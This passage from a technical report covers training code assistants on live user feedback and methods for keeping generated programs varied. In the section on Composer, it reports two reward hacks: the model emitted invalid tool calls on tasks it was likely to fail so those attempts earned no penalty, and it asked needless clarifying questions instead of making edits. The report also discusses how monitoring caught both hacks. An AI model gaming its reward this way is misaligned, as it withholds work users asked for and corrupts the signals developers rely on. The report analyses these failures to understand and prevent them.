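Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. At 40 per cent the expected reward is 0.15. At 20 per cent it is −0.05, so showing nothing is better. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

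The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore, but the figures are little evidence that the accepted code was better.

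Acceptance also depends on when a suggestion appears. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that users accepted 4.89 per cent of suggestions that appeared immediately. A fixed delay raised the rate to 15.43 per cent, and one that adapted to the user's behaviour raised it to 18.60 per cent. A developer who trains on acceptance without accounting for timing may reward code for appearing at a convenient moment.

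A model can also learn from prepared examples when not to edit code. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 65,914 examples, including 13,749 where the right response is to make no edit. This approach doesn't require users to reject unwanted suggestions first, but it depends on the developers choosing realistic examples.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method. Its editor plug-in counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds. The team lacked enough users, so it used scores from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, as the reward instead.

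After training, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. A 32-billion-parameter model without this training scored 6.5. The small model learned to write code that this AI judge scores highly, but RLinf did not report whether the suggested code worked or became less varied.

### Updating a coding agent every five hours

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, which can edit several files and run commands. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues run evaluations to check for significant declines before releasing the updated model.

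These updates are much smaller than the fully optimised rounds in the compounding formula, so setting T to the number of updates wouldn't give their combined effect. But many small changes can still add up if users consistently favour one style and each update starts from the last version. Small losses in quality can add up too, and if evaluations compare each version only with the one before it, ten successive drops could each be too small to notice. Comparing every version with a fixed earlier one would reveal the total decline.

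Cursor reported small gains in persisting edits and user satisfaction from its own A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different users received different versions. Response times also fell by 10.3 per cent, which could itself have made users less dissatisfied. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and none of its figures measures correctness or diversity.

Cursor also disclosed two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or use the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

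The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the researchers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

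Both hacks arise for the same reason that Tab sometimes shows nothing. When an attempt has a negative expected reward, any response that earns zero is better. Tab's designers wanted this behaviour because an unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer. Composer, however, was rewarded for avoiding difficult work that a user had asked it to do.

### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live feedback creates more opportunities for reward hacking but makes it harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. If the reward accurately captures what users want, a model can raise it only by getting better.

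The last step is true by definition if the rewards capture what users want, but the rewards for broken tool calls and needless questions did not. Cursor says it found the problem with needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, so users' reactions alone had not corrected the model's behaviour.

Monitoring can also expose reward hacking in simulated tasks, without live users. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor found reward hacking while training Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks and diagnosed it with automated monitoring tools. Live users can still reveal problems that nobody thought to monitor.

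Cursor's argument is strongest for failures that users notice immediately, such as an agent refusing to edit a file. It is much weaker for bugs that appear later, because Composer currently receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, and a program that passes a quick check can fail weeks afterwards.

A reward based on whether users keep code for an hour can favour a faulty program over a correct one. Suppose a program is easy to read but has a hidden bug, and 5 per cent of users find the bug and remove the program within an hour, rising to 60 per cent within a month. Another program is correct but harder to read, and 10 per cent of users remove it at once. After an hour, 95 per cent of users still have the faulty program and 90 per cent still have the correct one. After a month, only 40 per cent still have the faulty program, while 90 per cent still have the correct one.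 With an update every five hours, Cursor could train on the first-hour preference up to 144 times in a 30-day month.

To learn from the later failures, developers would have to connect each bug to the edit that caused it. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that does something similar for an agent's stored notes. When a developer records a verified fix, the system links it to the agent's earlier lookup of those notes. This can improve how the system later ranks the notes, but it doesn't train the model that writes the code.

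Such late reports would also be difficult to use for training. Waiting longer makes feedback more reliable, but by the time a bug appears, the model has gone through many updates, and the faulty edit came from an old version. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues prefer feedback on the current version because older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far.

Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by turning a late bug report into a test. Once a user reports that `max_run` fails on all-negative lists, they can add such a list to their simulated tasks and to the checks that every new version must pass. The test is useful whichever version wrote the faulty program. But someone has to find the bug first, and a test for one function may not stop the model from making the same kind of mistake in another.

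Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent and clearer as agents work for hours on their own, because users will judge a finished result instead of individual edits. A single judgment may then cover hundreds of actions, making it hard to tell which of them caused a failure. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short written hint at the point where the model made a mistake, then trains the model to act as it would with the hint even when the hint is absent. The company has used this method to correct coding style as well as wrong tool calls. It can target a specific mistake within a long session, but only if a person or another system has already identified that mistake.

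## Training methods that try to keep solutions varied

Developers can keep a model's solutions varied by changing the preference pairs, the loss, the reward or the way they sample programs. These changes preserve different kinds of variety, and researchers have tried some only on tasks other than programming.

### Preferring rare outputs

Developers often build a preference pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outputs for a prompt. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but choose the pairs differently:

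1. The model writes a pool of outputs for the prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Outputs that score close to the maximum form one group, and outputs that score close to the minimum form another. A setting called ρ determines how close. At 10 per cent, a group includes every output within a tenth of the range between the two extremes.
3. The rarest output in the high-scoring group becomes the preferred one, and the most typical output in the low-scoring group becomes the rejected one.

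An output can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses uncommon words, or if another language model classifies it as different.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the method on inventing people and writing stories, not on code. In one task, the model had to make up a person's first name, city of birth and job in a fixed format. When the researchers ran DPO on fresh samples throughout training, the number of distinct answers averaged 8.5 per cent of the number of valid outputs. With the new pairs, the average was 54.1 per cent, and nearly all outputs were valid in both cases. In another task, the model listed five words for a story. With ρ at 30 per cent, its lists contained 74.6 per cent more distinct words than after DPO, but their quality score was 6.4 per cent lower. The story task required 100 scored outputs per training prompt.

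A developer could score code by its test results. If the tests include an all-negative list, the faulty `max_run` goes into the low-scoring group and the unusual correct version into the high-scoring one. If the tests lack such a list, both programs pass, and the method still favours the unusual version because it is rarer. However, it would also favour a rare faulty program over a common correct one if both passed.

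The measure of rarity also needs care, because odd variable names make a program improbable without changing its algorithm. Comparing behaviour wouldn't help, because correct programs for a fully specified task all behave alike. To preserve different algorithms, the method would need a measure that distinguishes between them.

### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

The loss that Slocum and colleagues propose, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into its two parts. The model maximises

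E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy term, which rewards variety, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy term. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. For two outputs, the optimum becomes

odds of A after training = (odds of A before training)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

The table applies this to a style, A, that 60 per cent of judges prefer. It shows the share of outputs in style A if the reference model uses that style 50 per cent or 90 per cent of the time.

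| Weights | Reference writes A 50% of the time | Reference writes A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 0.1 (ordinary) | 98% | 99.8% |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88% | 96% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 69% | 78% |
| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 65% |
| α = 1, β = 1 (ordinary) | 60% | 93% |

Ordinary training with a beta of 1 also matches the judges' split when the reference model favours neither style at the start. But if the reference model already favours style A, ordinary training at that beta makes the imbalance worse. With separate weights, the model can stay close to the judges' split from either starting point.

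A large α also preserves bad code, just as a large β does in ordinary training. The new loss also depends less on how likely the reference model is to write an output. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, if two outputs have the same reward but the reference model writes one a million times less often, the rarer output still gets a quarter of the other's weight.

Slocum and colleagues therefore got their best results between the two extremes. On the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, their method did 10 per cent better than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Setting α to 1.2 times β worked fairly well at every level of difficulty. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that used style A half the time, that setting would still produce style A 97 per cent of the time, so the gains in mathematics don't depend on matching the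 judges' split.

The ratio α/β acts like a temperature on whole outputs instead of single tokens. Slocum and colleagues argue that this is safer because the most probable output before the change remains the most probable afterwards. In their chat experiments, quality fell more slowly than with ordinary temperature. But preserving the order of outputs doesn't by itself keep broken programs rare. In the earlier example of a 200-token program with the same small chance of error at every position, both kinds of temperature produce the same share of broken programs.

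### Training for coverage first

Verine and colleagues change the loss used earlier in training, when a model learns to imitate example texts. The standard loss gives every token in an example the same weight. An older alternative, GOLD, weights each token by the square root of the probability the model already gives it. A token with a probability of 81 per cent gets a weight of 0.9, and one with 1 per cent gets 0.1. The model therefore learns little from the unusual parts of its examples. Another older loss, Trunc, drops the examples to which the model gives the lowest probability.

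Verine and colleagues show that such losses favour precision (producing acceptable outputs) over recall (covering the range of acceptable outputs). They modified three of these losses to favour recall, which improved in most of their experiments. A developer can then lower the temperature to regain precision. This works better than raising the temperature of a model whose outputs lack variety.

Lowering the temperature removes rare mistakes much faster than it removes fairly common methods. Suppose a model trained for coverage solves a problem with a loop 50 per cent of the time, by sorting 30 per cent of the time and by recursion 20 per cent of the time. If it also has a 0.1 per cent chance of writing a wrong token at each of 200 positions, only 82 per cent of its programs are free of errors. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to more than 99.9 per cent, and the model still sorts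 24 per cent of the time and uses recursion 11 per cent of the time.

This only works if the unusual methods are much more probable than the mistakes. Preference training comes after imitation, so it could remove the added variety.

### Keeping a coding agent's attempts varied

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates entropy and cross-entropy when training agents that search files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Its method, EntroPO, adds up the log-probabilities of all the agent's actions and compares whole attempts.

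Each model was first fine-tuned on successful attempts by a stronger model, GLM-4.5. The fine-tuned model and GLM-4.5 then attempted a new set of problems. An attempt counted as preferred if its final code passed the tests, so the labels involved no human preferences. Finally, the fine-tuned model was trained on these labels using a version of DPO or KTO with an extra entropy term.

In the notation of Soft Preference Learning, EntroPO used an α of 0.11 and a β of 0.1, which is a small change from ordinary training. If two fixes both pass the tests and the reference model produces one of them 90 per cent of the time, a fully optimised ordinary model would keep that share, while EntroPO would lower it to 88 per cent.

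The table shows the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified with the KTO version.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | EntroPO, one attempt | EntroPO, one chosen from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.4 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 58.7 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of the entropy term, because any preference training might have improved on SFT. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen3-Coder-30B with ordinary multi-step DPO and KTO. EntroPO solved more problems than either, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. It led even with a single attempt, so greater variety among attempts can't explain the whole advantage.

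To choose one of the 16 attempts, the system applies these steps:

1. It discards attempts that ran out of steps or tokens.
2. It discards attempts that fail regression tests, which check that existing features still work.
3. It discards attempts to which a separately trained model gives less than a 1 per cent chance of success.
4. From the rest, it picks the attempt with the most steps on SWE-bench Verified, or the fewest on SWE-bench Lite.

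If a filter would remove every remaining attempt, the system skips it.

Yu and colleagues justify using different rules for the final choice by how clear the problem descriptions are. A long attempt may be thorough if the description is clear, but may indicate confusion if it is vague, and some descriptions in SWE-bench Lite are vague. On that benchmark, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 49.2 per cent of problems with the fewest-steps rule, 47.3 per cent with the most-steps rule and 47.1 per cent with a random choice. They recommend the most-steps rule when a developer knows nothing about the problems, so 47.3 per cent is a fairer guide to performance on an unfamiliar set of similar problems.

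They also compared the model's internal representations of ten attempts at the same problem. Average similarity, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.864 with the DPO version of EntroPO and 0.913 with ordinary DPO. But they used Qwen3-4B, which solves only about 5 per cent of the problems, so nearly all the variety they measured was among failed attempts.

### Rewarding a set of programs

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, reward several programs together. The model writes three programs in one reply, so it can take the earlier ones into account when it writes the next. Each program gets a list of results, with a 1 for every test it passes and a 0 for every test it fails. Training then draws 100 random sets of weights for the tests, finds the best program under each set and averages the winning scores:

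R(S) = E_w[max w · r(y)]

Here S is the set of programs in the reply, the maximum is over the programs y in S, r(y) is the list of test results for program y, and w is a set of weights that add up to 1. GRPO uses R(S) as the reward for the whole reply.

Suppose a problem has two tests. If all three programs pass only the first test, the expected reward is 0.5. If one program passes only the first test and another only the second, the expected reward is 0.75, because one of the programs passes whichever test has the larger weight. If any program passes both tests, the reward is 1, whatever the other two do.

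The method therefore encourages different partial solutions to problems the model can't yet solve. It doesn't reward a second correct algorithm, because all correct programs have the same test results. A reply that contains the unusual, correct `max_run` already gets the full reward, so adding a repaired version of the familiar one doesn't increase it.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 24,269 programming problems, one with this method and one with ordinary GRPO. They tested both on 279 later problems from LiveCodeBench, with 30 programs per problem. GRPO had the higher pass@1, but the new method overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The new method also had the higher best@k, the largest share of tests that any of k programs passes, and this lead widened with k.

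The researchers then ran OpenEvolve, a search system that asks a model to improve earlier programs based on their test results. In about 600 attempts per problem, the model trained with the new method kept finding solutions to hard problems, while the GRPO model soon stopped. The researchers selected the 50 hardest problems but report only the 32 for which both searches finished, and the other 18 could change the size of the difference. The search also had access to the tests that decided whether a problem was solved, and a developer with a new task may not have such tests.

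Three programs take more computation to write and check than one. In the programming experiment, the three programs had to fit into the same 4,096 tokens that GRPO could use for one, which may partly explain the lower pass@1. Giving GRPO three times as many samples during training did not close the gap on a reading-comprehension benchmark, but the researchers did not test this on code.

The method helped less with rewards designed to imitate human preferences. The researchers trained a model on five scores from a reward model, including helpfulness, honesty and how well an answer follows instructions. With one attempt, the new method's average score was 0.700, compared with 0.741 for GRPO. With about 50 attempts, the two were almost equal, at 0.776 and 0.779. The five scores mostly rose and fell together, so different answers could offer few trade-offs between them. A developer who wants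 several coding styles would need rewards that favor different styles.

### Getting variety without retraining

Raising the temperature requires no retraining and helped Codex when it had many attempts, but in code it mostly adds broken programs. Yu and colleagues varied the temperature of an agent trained with ordinary KTO from 0.5 to 1.8 and found no benefit, with performance falling above 0.9. On reading comprehension, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found that raising the GRPO model's temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 slightly increased its best score among 30 answers, from 0.767 to 0.788. Their own method reached 0.847 at a temperature of 0.7.

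A developer can also ask a model for several different answers in one reply. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this on models before training them. The best score among 30 answers rose from 0.423 to 0.506 on reading comprehension but fell from 0.714 to 0.334 on a maze task. Asking for variety can therefore lower scores if the model hasn't been trained to provide it.

PlanSearch, a method from 2024, searches over plans in ordinary language before the model writes any code. This could avoid the main problem with temperature, because the developer can use a high temperature for the plan and a lower one for the code. In the earlier example of a model that strongly favours a loop, 1.7 per cent of outputs at a temperature of 2 were working programs that sort. If the model chose its plan at a temperature of 2 and wrote the code at 1, the figure would be about 12 per cent.

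This calculation assumes that the model follows its plan and writes sorting code as reliably as it writes a loop. Two plans can also describe the same algorithm in different words. A higher pass@k wouldn't prove that planning recovers distinct algorithms, because a plan may only help the model implement its usual algorithm correctly. To tell whether it does recover them, researchers would have to compare the algorithms in the finished programs.

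### When variety is worth its cost

Suppose a narrow model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest. A more varied model can solve 80 per cent of the problems, but each attempt at those succeeds 40 per cent of the time. With one attempt per problem, the narrow model solves 50 per cent of the set and the varied model solves 32 per cent. With two attempts, the varied model is slightly ahead at 51 per cent, and with five it reaches 74 per cent. These gains depend on having tests that can identify a working program.

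Weak tests limit the benefit of extra attempts. On a hard problem, 1 per cent of programs might be correct, while another 2 per cent are wrong but pass the tests. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but each passing program still has only a one-in-three chance of being correct. At that point, improving the tests helps more than generating another hundred programs.

For tasks with good tests and room for many attempts, the most relevant evidence comes from Vector Policy Optimization on contest problems and EntroPO on changes to existing projects. Soft Preference Learning and Diverse Preference Optimization suit cases where people want different things from code that already works, such as different styles, but neither has comparable results on programs.

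All these results come from the researchers who proposed the methods. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained only one model per method on each task, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. Neither they nor Yu and colleagues compared their method with the other's, and the two experiments used different models and benchmarks, so the scores don't show which method works better.

A user who sees only one answer usually gains little from variety and may lose some reliability, but the benefit can be greater across many users. Suppose a narrow model and a varied one each have a 5 per cent chance of giving a user a vulnerable program. If 1,000 companies make the same request, the varied model gives about 50 of them a vulnerable program. The narrow model gives all of them the same program, which is usually safe, but if it is vulnerable, all 1,000 companies have the same security hole.
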